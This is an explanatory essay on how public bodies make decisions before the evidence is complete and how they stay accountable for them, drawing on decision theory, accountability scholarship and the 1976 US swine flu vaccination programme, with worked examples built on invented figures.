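# How public bodies decide before the evidence is complete, and how they stay accountable

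## What it means to decide before the evidence is complete, and to answer for it

Public bodies often have to act before anyone knows what their decisions will lead to. Parliaments vote on emergency laws, health authorities close buildings and regulators withdraw products while the studies that would settle the matter are still running. States have developed procedures for making such decisions, including formal findings, special voting thresholds, expiry dates, provisional rules and later reviews. Most of these procedures save time by postponing or dropping a step at which someone else could have objected, which may make the body less accountable.

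In a fictional example, a town's health director learns at six on a Friday evening that eleven people in one district have the same severe stomach infection, and that a water main there broke two days earlier. A laboratory can test the water for the bacterium, but the culture takes 72 hours to grow. The director can shut off the supply to 40,000 people and a hospital, or leave it running over the weekend.

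She has *incomplete information* because she must choose before she knows what each option will lead to, or how likely each outcome is. If she shuts off the water and the culture comes back clean, she has raised a *false alarm*, an action against a threat that turns out to be absent or small. If she leaves it running and the bacterium is there, the result is a *missed threat*. Under the town's law, she may order a shutdown once she signs a *finding*, a formal statement that the conditions for using the power are met. The shutdown is a *provisional measure* because it lapses after seven days unless the town council extends it. The following Thursday she must explain her decision to the council, which can question her and dismiss her. That makes the council her *forum*, and their relationship is one of *accountability*.

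### What more time can cure

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished two kinds of incomplete information. In cases of *risk*, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records. In cases of *uncertainty*, they do not know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Suppose the waterworks has records of 400 earlier pipe breaks followed by illness, and the water was to blame in 120 of them. The director then faces a 30 per cent risk that the water is to blame this time. If the main runs beside a new kind of plant that no waterworks has ever had nearby, she can still name the two possible laboratory results, but she has no past cases from which to calculate a probability.

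Readers of Knight's distinction tend to forget that, for a single decision taken on its own, he thought it made no practical difference whether the odds were measurable, because people put a rough number on their opinion and then treat it like any other gamble. The distinction starts to matter when somebody can group cases. A national agency that handles hundreds of water alerts a year can expect some of its errors to cancel out, unlike a town director who handles one in her career. Whether the odds are measurable also affects how a public body can be held to account, a point Knight, writing about business, had no reason to consider. A council can check the director's figure of 30 per cent against 400 records, but if she had no records it can only examine her judgement.

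In a third condition, worse than either, the decision-maker has not even listed the outcome that will matter. Knight gave it only a sentence, on events so unexpected that one could hardly call them errors of judgement. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), call it limited awareness. They imagine a conservationist who considers releasing a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus she wants to get rid of. She allows for the moth eating the cactus or leaving it alone, but has not considered that it might eat the native plants instead. (Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it worked, though some other imported pest controls there ended badly.) The health director would be in the same position if it had never occurred to her that draining old pipes can draw dirty groundwater in through the joints. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list other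 names for the idea, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics, "state space uncertainty" in philosophy and "bolts from the blue" in management theory.

Waiting helps least with risk, because another week with the same 400 records leaves the figure at 30 per cent. Only the culture of this particular water would settle the question, and by the time the result arrives on Monday evening, people will have been drinking the water for three more days. Waiting does reduce uncertainty if it produces measurements or further cases. Fifty incidents beside plants of the new kind would begin to turn the uncertainty into risk, but if a situation never recurs, there will be no further cases to learn from.

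More time can reveal some of the outcomes nobody has listed, but not all of them. An engineer from another town might mention the groundwater if somebody called her. Other surprises appear only after a body has acted. Steele and Stefánsson expect this of solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. They argue that we can predict surprises without knowing what they will be, and that we should expect them when an action is unprecedented or a situation is very complicated. They propose adding a column for "something else" to the decision table and giving it a rough value, so that a cautious body could turn down an option that looks good on the listed outcomes alone. It is less clear how anyone would arrive at that value. They point out that people happily attend a film festival for the sake of discoveries they cannot yet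 name, but those people can draw on their experience of other festivals, and nobody has experience of cooling a planet.

Waiting also has a drawback, whatever kind of ignorance a public body faces. Learning takes time, as Knight observed, and both the situation and the learner change in the meantime. An outbreak measured on Monday, for example, will be different by Friday. A body must therefore sometimes choose between acting early on weak evidence, and perhaps being wrong, or waiting for strong evidence, and perhaps acting too late. This choice is known as the evidence dilemma.

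### False alarms and missed threats

Public bodies often have to make yes-or-no decisions from evidence that comes in degrees. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, explained that anyone making a diagnosis needs a threshold to do this. Scurich (2022) gives the example of a government watch list. However accurate the index of dangerousness behind the list, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones. The government will therefore misclassify some people wherever it sets the threshold, and moving the threshold changes which ones.

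Some made-up figures show the size of the effect. Suppose a national authority scores 1,000 water alerts, of which 50 concern contaminated water and 950 concern clean water. The scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the contaminated group's average is 1.5 standard deviations higher.

| The authority shuts off the water when the score is above | False alarms (of 950) | Missed threats (of 50) |
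|---|---|---|
| the clean group's average | 475 | 3 |
| the midpoint between the averages | 215 | 11 |
| the contaminated group's average | 63 | 25 |
| the midpoint, after a better test moves the averages 3 standard deviations apart | 63 | 3 |

The first three rows use the same evidence and differ only in the threshold. The strictest rule produces 412 fewer false alarms than the laxest but lets 22 more contaminated supplies through. Only the better test in the last row reduces both kinds of error. Statisticians call the distance between the two averages *d′* ("d prime"), and it measures how well the evidence separates the groups, whatever the threshold. Psych Web's *Theory of Signal Detection* gives an example from research on memory under hypnosis. Hypnotised people become readier to say yes, so they accept more true memories and more false ones, but their *d′* stays the same.

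If a public body is reading its evidence badly, it could reduce both kinds of error without collecting more, for example by adopting a statistical aid. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, complained that people who make yes-or-no diagnoses neglect such aids, even though they are known to improve the chances of being right. Once a body is making the best use of its evidence, it can reduce one error only by increasing the other. The right balance depends on how bad each error is, which the bell curves don't show.

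When real threats are rare, even a strict authority will raise more false alarms than it catches threats. In the table, it raises 63 false alarms and catches 25 threats. A parliament that looked only at the list of false alarms might take this for carelessness. All of these figures depend on a long run of comparable alerts. The trade-off still exists in a one-off emergency, but nobody can read the error rates off a curve.

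### Answering for a decision

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is much narrower than ordinary political usage, in which "accountability" can mean almost anything good about a government, and its advantage is that one can check whether it applies.

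Under Bovens's definition, an actor must explain itself to a forum, so a press release addressed to no one in particular does not count. The actor must feel obliged to come forward, though the obligation can be informal. Consequences, which can include a ruined reputation, must be possible but need not follow. A council that hears a director out and thanks her has still held her to account. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get results without the power to punish anyone formally, and because a forum's verdict may be favourable.

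In practice, the director will answer to several forums. The council asks whether her decision was politically sensible, a court asks whether it was lawful, an auditor asks what it cost, her professional association asks whether it met professional standards, and residents' groups ask why nobody told them sooner. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, since each forum applies its own criteria and may reach its own verdict. Forums also face the problem of many hands, because so many people handle a decision in a large organisation that outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what. Bovens also accepts that there can be too much accountability, when forums accumulate and make officials rigid.

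Transparency, control before the act and legality all resemble accountability, but each of the four can exist without the others. Suppose the director shuts off the water without legal power and without asking anyone, and posts every test result and email online. If nobody can make her answer questions, she has only been transparent. If she instead acts in secret, still without legal power, after a ministry official privately agrees, and nobody ever raises the matter again, there has only been control before the act. If the law gives her the power and she uses it quietly, on her own authority and without answering to any forum, her conduct is only lawful. If she acts without legal power, publicity or permission, but then has to justify herself to a closed session of the council, which dismisses her, she has only been accountable.

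In practice, a government can act lawfully without being fully accountable for its decisions. Khoury, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Governments' accountability for Canada's pandemic response*, point to Quebec's Public Health Act, which protects the government and its ministers from liability for acts done in good faith under a declared health emergency. In their reading, this covers almost every decision the province took during the pandemic. Citizens can still bring a constitutional challenge, and the government must then show that its limits on their rights were proportionate, but not that its measures were wise or effective.

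Control is harder to separate from accountability. Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009) distinguishes control before the act, through the mandate; ongoing control, in which the body that delegated the power keeps steering its use; and control after the act. Only the last is accountability in Bovens's sense. Her interviews suggested that some European Union agencies had less freedom in practice than on paper, because the European Commission kept intervening. She argued that an agency's lack of accountability matters less in such cases, since the agency decided little. That seems right about the agency, but someone still has to answer for the decision. If the ministry dictated the shutdown by telephone, the ministry ought to explain it on Thursday.

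### Why speed and accountability conflict, and how far

The checks people want on public decisions take time. In the invented town, telephoning the hospital and other large users takes Friday evening, writing out proper reasons takes the night, and the council needs 48 hours' notice to meet. It would vote on Monday morning, a few hours before the laboratory could have given it the answer. Emergency laws save time by removing steps. Khoury and colleagues counted fifty emergency powers in the public health legislation of Canada's provinces and territories. Authorities can use them without first consulting elected representatives, and some also remove requirements for waiting periods, written form or search warrants. Each of these steps slowed the authorities down, but most also gave somebody a chance to object.

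Yet accountability, as Bovens defines it, comes after the fact. Consulting the hospital is participation, and a council vote before the shutdown is control. A director who skips both avoids the people who could have stopped her, but she still has to explain herself on Thursday. Knowing this may also affect what she does on Friday, because officials anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust. *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, 2024) makes a similar argument about a related problem. Legislators who want an agency to be both competent and under control need not give up one to get the other, it argues, because they can adjust the independence of the agency's decisions and of its decision-makers separately.

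A later check does not entirely remove the conflict. It cannot undo a weekend without water, and it depends on a record that somebody has to make while events are still unfolding. How much of the conflict remains depends on where the checks come in a procedure.

Some of the checks that apply before a public body acts don't delay it in an emergency, because a legislature can settle in advance, by statute, who may act, for how long, and which measurement, or *trigger*, permits or requires action. Others fall between the alarm and the decision: a second signature, a written finding, consultation, expert advice, or a vote. These slow the body down, but they are also the only checks that let someone else stop a bad decision in a particular case before it does harm.

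While a measure is in force, the public body can report at intervals, a court can suspend the measure, and an expiry date can force the government to ask for more time. Khoury and colleagues want governments to account to the legislature periodically when they renew an emergency, and to publish regular reports on the data they had, the advice they received and their reasons for preferring one measure to the alternatives. They would allow those reports to appear some time after the measure starts, so that they can also cover compliance and enforcement. Such checks hold the government to account for what it has already done and also give others some control over what it does next.

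Audits, inquiries, lawsuits and elections come after the measure, as does the final report that some emergency laws require. These checks don't delay the measure, and they can draw on the best evidence. But by then the damage may be permanent, and the officials responsible may have moved on. The required report can also be limited. Khoury and colleagues found no Canadian jurisdiction that required it to evaluate the health, social and economic consequences of the emergency. A forum that meets at this stage also knows the outcome. The council on Thursday has the laboratory result that the director lacked on Friday, and it has to decide whether to judge her by how she decided, given what she could have known (process accountability), or by how things turned out (outcome accountability).

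## Whether to act now, wait, or act for a limited time

A public body that suspects an activity is dangerous can allow it permanently, ban it permanently, wait for evidence before deciding, or restrict it for a limited time and then decide again. The health director's seven-day shutdown was an example of the last option. The best choice depends on how likely the danger is, how useful the coming evidence will be, and how easily the body can reverse its decision after acting.

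### An example with two periods

Suppose there is a 30 per cent probability that an activity is dangerous. Restricting it costs 10 million a period whether or not it is dangerous. Leaving it unrestricted costs 40 million a period if it is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. There are two periods, and at the end of the first everyone learns whether the activity is dangerous.

| Plan | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Expected loss |
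|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 80 | 0 | 24 |
| Restrict permanently | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then decide | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Restrict provisionally, then decide | 20 | 10 | 13 |

If the body waits, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing 40 in the first period, an average loss of 12. In the second period it restricts the activity only if the danger has turned out to be real, which adds 30 per cent of 10, or 3. If it restricts provisionally, it loses 10 in the first period for certain and then the same 3 on average. Provisional restriction is better because its first-period loss is 10, compared with an average of 12 for waiting.

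The *value of information* is the amount by which information lowers the expected loss of the best plan. If the body could never learn whether the activity was dangerous, its best plan would be to restrict it throughout, with an expected loss of 20. Learning the truth after one period lowers the expected loss to 13, so the information is worth 7. A test that gave the answer immediately would be worth 14, because the body would restrict the activity only if it was dangerous, which lowers the expected loss to 6. A test that could not change what the body does is worth nothing to it, however accurate the test is, so no test has any value to a body that has already banned the activity permanently.

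### Which mistakes a body can take back

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines decisions about developing wild land. Land left wild can still be built on next year, but land that has been built on cannot be restored if it turns out to have been more valuable wild. A planner who expects to learn more should therefore lean further towards preservation than one who ignores the chance of learning, even if both are indifferent to risk. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) develops the same idea, which Henry worked on in France. Economists call the extra value of preservation its *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

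In the example, the permanent ban is the irreversible commitment. If the body leaves the activity free for one period and learns nothing, it expects to lose 12 in that period and another 10 when it then restricts the activity, for a total of 22. If it learns the truth, the total expected loss falls to 15. The difference of 7 is the quasi-option value of waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, warns against confusing this with the option value used in investment theory, which measures the net gain from keeping the choice open. Here the net gain is 5, the difference between a loss of 20 under a permanent ban and 15 from waiting. It is 2 less than the quasi-option value because leaving the activity free in the first period adds 2 to the expected loss.

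*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) argues that a firm should commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information the firm would gain by waiting. A public body can apply the same test. Deferring a permanent ban loses 2 but gains information worth 7, so the body should defer it. Deferring a provisional restriction also loses 2 but gains nothing, because the truth will come out anyway and the body can then lift the restriction. It should therefore restrict at once. The danger and the evidence are the same in both cases, and the answers differ only because the body can reverse the restriction but not the ban.

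The harm may be irreversible too. If a species dies out while officials wait, no later restriction will bring it back. In the example, suppose one period of dangerous activity does damage that continues into the second period whatever the body does. Waiting then leads to a loss of 24, the same as never acting, and the case for early restriction becomes much stronger.

But a remedy can also leave costs that nobody can recover. The OECD gives the example of spending on equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, calls such spending a sunk cost and argues that it gives a firm a reason to wait when it can. Suppose that restricting the activity requires monitoring equipment that costs 4 and has no resale value. A body that acts provisionally now expects to lose 17. A body that waits expects to lose 16.2, because it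 buys the equipment only if the danger is real, so waiting is slightly better. A new agency, with its staff and the firms that have adapted to its rules, may be even harder to undo than a purchase of equipment. Acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses, so the body has to compare those losses before it decides.

The prospect of learning does not always favour the more flexible choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about quasi-option value need changing when a planner can develop land gradually instead of all at once. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people strongly resist giving up welfare in one period for more in another.

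### When a restriction outlives its reason

The expected loss of 13 for provisional action is correct only if the body lifts the restriction as soon as it learns that the activity is safe. It may not do so, because officials may not want to admit a false alarm or the restriction may have acquired defenders. When a measure outlasts the reason for it, this is called *entrenchment*. Let *q* be the probability that the restriction survives a finding of safety. There is a 70 per cent chance that the activity is safe, and keeping the restriction would then waste 10, so entrenchment adds 7*q* to the expected loss. The new total, 13 + 7*q*, is lower than the expected loss of 15 from waiting only if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

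Provisional action loses its advantage if restricting the activity also stops the evidence from arriving. A town that closes a bridge because it might sway under heavy traffic will not find out whether it does. At the end of the first period the body knows no more than before, so it restricts again and loses 20 in all, as much as under a permanent ban. If it waits instead, it loses 15, because the evidence keeps coming in.

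Whether a body should act early therefore depends partly on how reliable a later review will be. Early action is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 25 per cent if the body always lifts restrictions that prove unnecessary, but only above 40 per cent if it never does. A legislature that can force a government to reconsider, for instance by setting an expiry date, gives that government better grounds for acting on weak evidence. Here speed and accountability support each other, because a forum that meets after the decision makes it less risky to decide quickly. But someone who distrusts the review can reasonably oppose a provisional measure even while agreeing with its supporters about the danger.

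### Choosing without a known probability

The analysis so far assumed that the body knew the probability of danger. When it does not, it can still minimise its *expected loss* by using its best estimate. With an unknown probability *p*, the expected loss is 50*p* from waiting and 10 + 10*p* from provisional action, if there is no entrenchment. Waiting therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is below 0.25, and provisional action does when *p* is above it.

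The usual objection is that the estimate may be little more than a guess, and that the calculation makes it look like a measurement. One reply is that the body doesn't need an exact figure, only whether the probability of danger is above or below 25 per cent. If one expert puts it at 40 per cent and another at 70 per cent, both should favour provisional action. If their estimates fall on either side of 25 per cent, the calculation at least shows that their disagreement affects the decision.

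Two other rules don't require probabilities. Under the *worst-case* rule, a public body chooses the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, it first works out each plan's regret in each possible situation. Regret is how much worse the plan does than the best plan for that situation. The body then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Worst loss | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Largest regret |
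|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Restrict permanently | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then decide | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Restrict provisionally, then decide | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The worst-case rule cannot choose between the permanent and the provisional restriction, although the provisional one costs half as much if the activity is safe. It also gives the same answer whether the probability of danger is one in two or one in a million. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, examined a large class of policy choices in which even unlimited data would leave a range of possible answers. They proved that a body following the worst-case rule could ignore all its data and still do as well as possible by that rule's standard. Some versions of the precautionary principle come close to this rule, and its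 defenders reply that it is meant for ruinous harms about which nobody can estimate anything. This is fair where one option has a ruinous worst case and the others do not. The rule would not have helped the health director, because shutting off a hospital's water could also kill people.

Under minimax regret, the body should act provisionally, as it should under the expected-loss rule at 30 per cent. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for minimax regret, most recently in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), because credible research usually narrows down a policy's effects without determining them exactly. The standard objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes subsidising the activity, which would gain 25 if it is safe and lose 100 if it is dangerous. The subsidy's largest regret is 80, so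 the body would not choose it. But 25 is now the best possible result if the activity is safe, which raises the largest regret of restricting provisionally to 35. The largest regret of waiting is still 30, so under the rule the body should now wait.

A defender can answer that a body does choose from a particular list of options, and that its critics will compare its choice with what else it could have done. This answer works only if the list is fair, because an official who drafts the options for a minister can change the recommendation by adding one he expects the minister to reject.

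Minimax regret shares a weakness with the worst-case rule, because it favors provisional action however small the probability of danger. Entrenchment doesn't change the result here. Even if the restriction is certain to remain after a finding of safety, its largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for waiting. A body worried that it won't be able to reverse course needs at least a rough probability to decide when that worry should stop it from acting.

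### Treating similar people differently

The discussion so far has assumed that the body must treat everyone alike. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, proposed that a planner who doesn't know which treatment is better should give different treatments to people who look the same on the available evidence. Investors spread their money over several shares for a similar reason.

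Suppose the body provisionally restricts the activity in three quarters of its districts and waits in the rest, and that losses are proportional to the number of districts. Its regret is 7.5 if the activity is dangerous, because it left a quarter of the districts unrestricted, and also 7.5 if the activity is safe, because it restricted the other three quarters. This maximum regret is lower than that of any of the four uniform plans. At a 30 per cent probability of danger, the mixture has an expected loss of 13.5, slightly more than restricting everywhere. But if evidence comes only from places where the activity continues, restricting everywhere has an expected loss of 20, which is 6.5 more than the mixture, because the mixture keeps some districts open.

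A public body can also change the share of people given each option as it learns. Manski's *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* describes a planner who must treat a new group of patients each period, with either a familiar treatment or a new one. The usual practice is to judge the new treatment in a short trial, by early signs that stand in for the outcomes people care about. A planner who divides each group between the two treatments can adjust the division as the outcomes themselves appear.

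The obvious objection is that treating people differently is unfair when nothing relevant distinguishes them. Manski (2025) discusses this preference for equal treatment in a later chapter of the same name. Drawing lots could address the objection by giving everyone the same chance of each treatment, though this will not satisfy those who care about what people actually receive. Also, if the danger spreads, as an infection does, unrestricted districts can harm the restricted ones, and the simple averages above no longer apply.

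### Plans that say what would change them

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making* for problems where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations in which it does badly, then revise the plan or compare it with another. They want a plan that performs tolerably across many futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

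The two-period example is simple enough to do this by hand. With no entrenchment and a 30 per cent probability of danger, provisional action does worse than waiting if a period of dangerous activity costs less than about 33, rather than the 40 originally assumed. With the original costs, it does worse if the probability of danger is below 25 per cent, or if the restriction is more than 29 per cent likely to outlive its purpose. Council members who disagree about the probability of danger might still agree to make the review more reliable. However, the analysts have to choose which assumptions to vary and what counts as doing badly, and even thousands of simulated futures will omit those that nobody has thought of.

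*Adaptive pathways*, an approach that the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed for water management, involves planning in advance to change course. A dyke of a given height, for example, protects a town only until the sea has risen by a certain amount. Planners estimate when each measure will stop being good enough, map which measures could follow it, and name the signals they will watch. They have to start replacing the dyke some time before it stops protecting the town, because the replacement takes years to build.

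Health authorities learned a similar lesson from the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Infectious disease pandemic planning and response* reports that many countries found their planning assumptions did not match the pandemic's impact, and that this showed the need for adaptable policies. A signal is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. When the United States government prepared for a different swine influenza in 1976, the main dispute was whether a signal would come early enough.

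### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 an illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one of them died after an overnight hike. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine influenza virus in him and three others. Experts believed a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people. Hardly anyone under fifty had antibodies against such a virus. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the events that followed, and was written for a new health secretary who wanted lessons for his own decisions. By March, they report, investigators had found thirteen sick men and signs of up to 500 infections at Fort Dix, but no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

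The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody said so in the meeting. Some may also have had separate figures in mind for the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be severe. If both were 2 per cent, the chance of a severe pandemic would be one in 2,500. Russell Alexander, a public health specialist from the University of Washington, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, he got no answer.

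Within days the CDC's director, David Sencer, had written a memorandum that combined making the vaccine, planning, immunisation and surveillance in a single decision, due within two weeks. Manufacturing did need a decision that soon. Companies grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished their work for the coming season. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that they would normally now have slaughtered the roosters, and production could not have resumed for several months. But injections could not begin before the summer, so the government could have ordered the vaccine in March, continued planning, and decided whether to inject it once it existed. It would have lost no time and gained several months of evidence. Keeping that option open would have used most of the money, because the vaccine accounted for about $100 million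 of the estimated $134 million.

The officials had reasons for deciding only once. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, told Neustadt and Fineberg that the White House had no time to create extra decisions for the president. A colleague had warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sencer's memorandum offered four options, and Neustadt and Fineberg thought he had framed three of them to be rejected. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress to fund enough vaccine for everyone in the country.

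By June there was still no outbreak, even in the southern hemisphere, where the influenza season was approaching its peak. Trials had shown that a single dose worked poorly for children, who had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, argued for keeping the doses ready and training volunteers to give them quickly. The CDC replied that a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two months, while immunisation would take two to three months and the vaccine another two weeks to work. On those figures, waiting had little value because the evidence would come too late to use.

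Neustadt and Fineberg question the assumptions behind the CDC's estimate, including that emergency clinics would open six days a week. One state health commissioner told them afterwards that in six weeks his state could have vaccinated everyone it could ever reach. Immunity takes another two weeks to develop, so the total would still have been eight weeks, about as long as the CDC expected the virus to take to spread. The case for stockpiling was therefore weaker than it looks now that we know no pandemic came. The failure to answer Alexander is harder to excuse, because officials could have written down what would change the plan without delaying it.

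Nobody in the government made the kind of calculation that might have settled how large the programme should be. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976), working outside the government, made one using anonymous estimates from experts, some of whom had sat on the CDC's committee. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without any prevention. If the probability of an epidemic was 10 per cent, offering everyone the vaccine did not give the greatest net benefit. Vaccinating people aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59 per cent accepted. The analysis appeared on 30 September, the day before the injections began.

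A cruder calculation shows why the committee members' unspoken probability estimates mattered. If the vaccine had prevented the whole $6 billion loss, a programme costing about $137 million would have paid for itself if the probability of a pandemic was just over 2 per cent. If the vaccine had prevented only part of the loss, the probability would have had to be higher. The members' private estimates started at 2 per cent, so some may have supported a programme that was hard to justify on their own estimates. Sencer and his superior had been proud of refusing to give a number. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that stating one lets people compare their judgements and makes everyone explain their reasons.

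One committee member, Reuel Stallones, later explained the reasoning with a table of four cells, in which public health suffered only if there was a pandemic and no programme. This amounts to setting the cost of restriction in the two-period example to zero, so that the body should act on any probability, however small. But mass immunisation could do harm even without a pandemic. In late November doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness, among people who had received the vaccine. Later data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, though the risk was still only about one in 105,000. Among the more than 40 million people vaccinated, that would mean roughly 400 cases.

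The government suspended the programme on 16 December. It had continued despite nine months without an outbreak, which fits the idea of entrenchment. Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, still hold that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They point out that the risk from the vaccine would have looked small if the virus had been spreading. But they accept that making the programme the president's own initiative made it harder to modify or stop.

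The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that the health department should set points for formal re-evaluation when it decides on very limited evidence. Sencer objected that officials had reconsidered the programme in June, July and December. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg reply that a review also needs a public list of the assumptions behind the original decision. Two of those assumptions, that one dose per person would be enough and that no liability law would be needed, proved wrong in 1976. With a list, officials could have seen which parts of the plan were no longer sound.

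They suggest that Sencer could have prepared for mass immunisation but started it only after a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Only one later case, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs, so such a trigger would almost certainly have left the vaccine in storage. If a pandemic had come and spread faster than people could be vaccinated, the trigger would not have prevented the deaths. But the officials could have answered the charge that they left the vaccine in the refrigerator, because they would have said in March what they were waiting for, when Congress and the public could still have objected.

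## How many people must agree before a body acts

In the invented town, the health director can shut off the water on her own signature. The law could instead require a second signature, a council vote or the consent of several offices, if the added protection is worth the delay.

### Being overruled and reaching agreement

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, asks which voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing what the group would vote on. *External costs* are the costs she expects to bear because of what others do, in this case when the group decides against her. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort she expects to spend on reaching agreement. As the number of people who must agree rises, external costs fall and decision-making costs rise. External costs reach zero at unanimity, because she can then veto anything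 that would hurt her. She should choose the number that makes the total of the two costs smallest.

Decision-making costs rise fastest near unanimity because a member who holds out becomes harder to replace, according to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of the same book. If five members of a nine-member council must agree and one of the five demands too much, the other four can turn to somebody else. If all nine must agree, every member has a veto and a reason to bargain hard. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about a simple majority, writing in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that 51 per cent of voters did not seem much preferable to 49.

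They counted bargains that never happen as a decision-making cost. Delay fits that category too, though they did not discuss emergencies. The following made-up figures are for a council of nine.

| Members who must agree | External cost | Hours to reach agreement | Total if an hour costs 1 | Total if an hour costs 3 | Total if an hour costs 3 and external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 81 | 83 | 163 |
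| 4 | 50 | 9 | 59 | 77 | 127 |
| 5 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 76 | 116 |
| 6 | 30 | 16 | 46 | 78 | 108 |
| 7 | 20 | 24 | 44 | 92 | 112 |
| 8 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 130 | 140 |
| 9 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 270 | 270 |

In ordinary times the best threshold is seven. When each hour of delay does three times as much harm, it falls to five. But emergency measures can do more harm to the people who opposed them, for example by closing their businesses. If that harm doubles as well, the best threshold is six. Urgency therefore doesn't always justify a much lower threshold. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want stricter voting rules for decisions that came closer to taking away their rights or property.

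A public body can also reduce external costs without changing the threshold. A shutdown that lapses after seven days harms its opponents less than a permanent one, and compensation would reduce the harm further. Buchanan and Tullock thought that charging the people who benefit from a decision could also replace a stricter voting rule.

Their argument depends on nobody knowing which side they will be on in later votes. They accepted that it hardly applies to a society divided into permanent camps. If the town's shutdowns always affect the same district, that district's residents have good reason to want more protection than the average voter would choose.

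### Reviewers who make mistakes

Buchanan and Tullock's voters disagree because their interests differ, but in an emergency, people who want the same thing may still disagree about whether the threat is real. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied such errors of judgement in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one unit can approve it. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees and asked how large each kind of organisation should be when every further evaluation costs something.

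Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves a justified action with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3. If both must approve, a justified action passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either can approve alone, an action fails only when both reject it, so a justified action passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and an unjustified one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

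In the last two columns of the table, the reviewers are no longer independent. Half the time they all follow the same briefing, which is as accurate as a single reviewer.

| Rule | Justified, independent | Unjustified, independent | Justified, shared briefing | Unjustified, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| Both of two | 0.640 | 0.090 | 0.720 | 0.195 |
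| Either of two | 0.960 | 0.510 | 0.880 | 0.405 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.848 | 0.258 |
| Either of two to start, then two of three others to continue | 0.860 | 0.110 | 0.830 | 0.205 |

Requiring two independent reviewers to agree produces fewer false alarms but more missed threats than relying on one. A majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer because it draws on more evidence. Sah (1991) warns against expecting too much from adding still more reviewers. The engineering proof that unreliable components can form a completely reliable system requires an infinite number of them.

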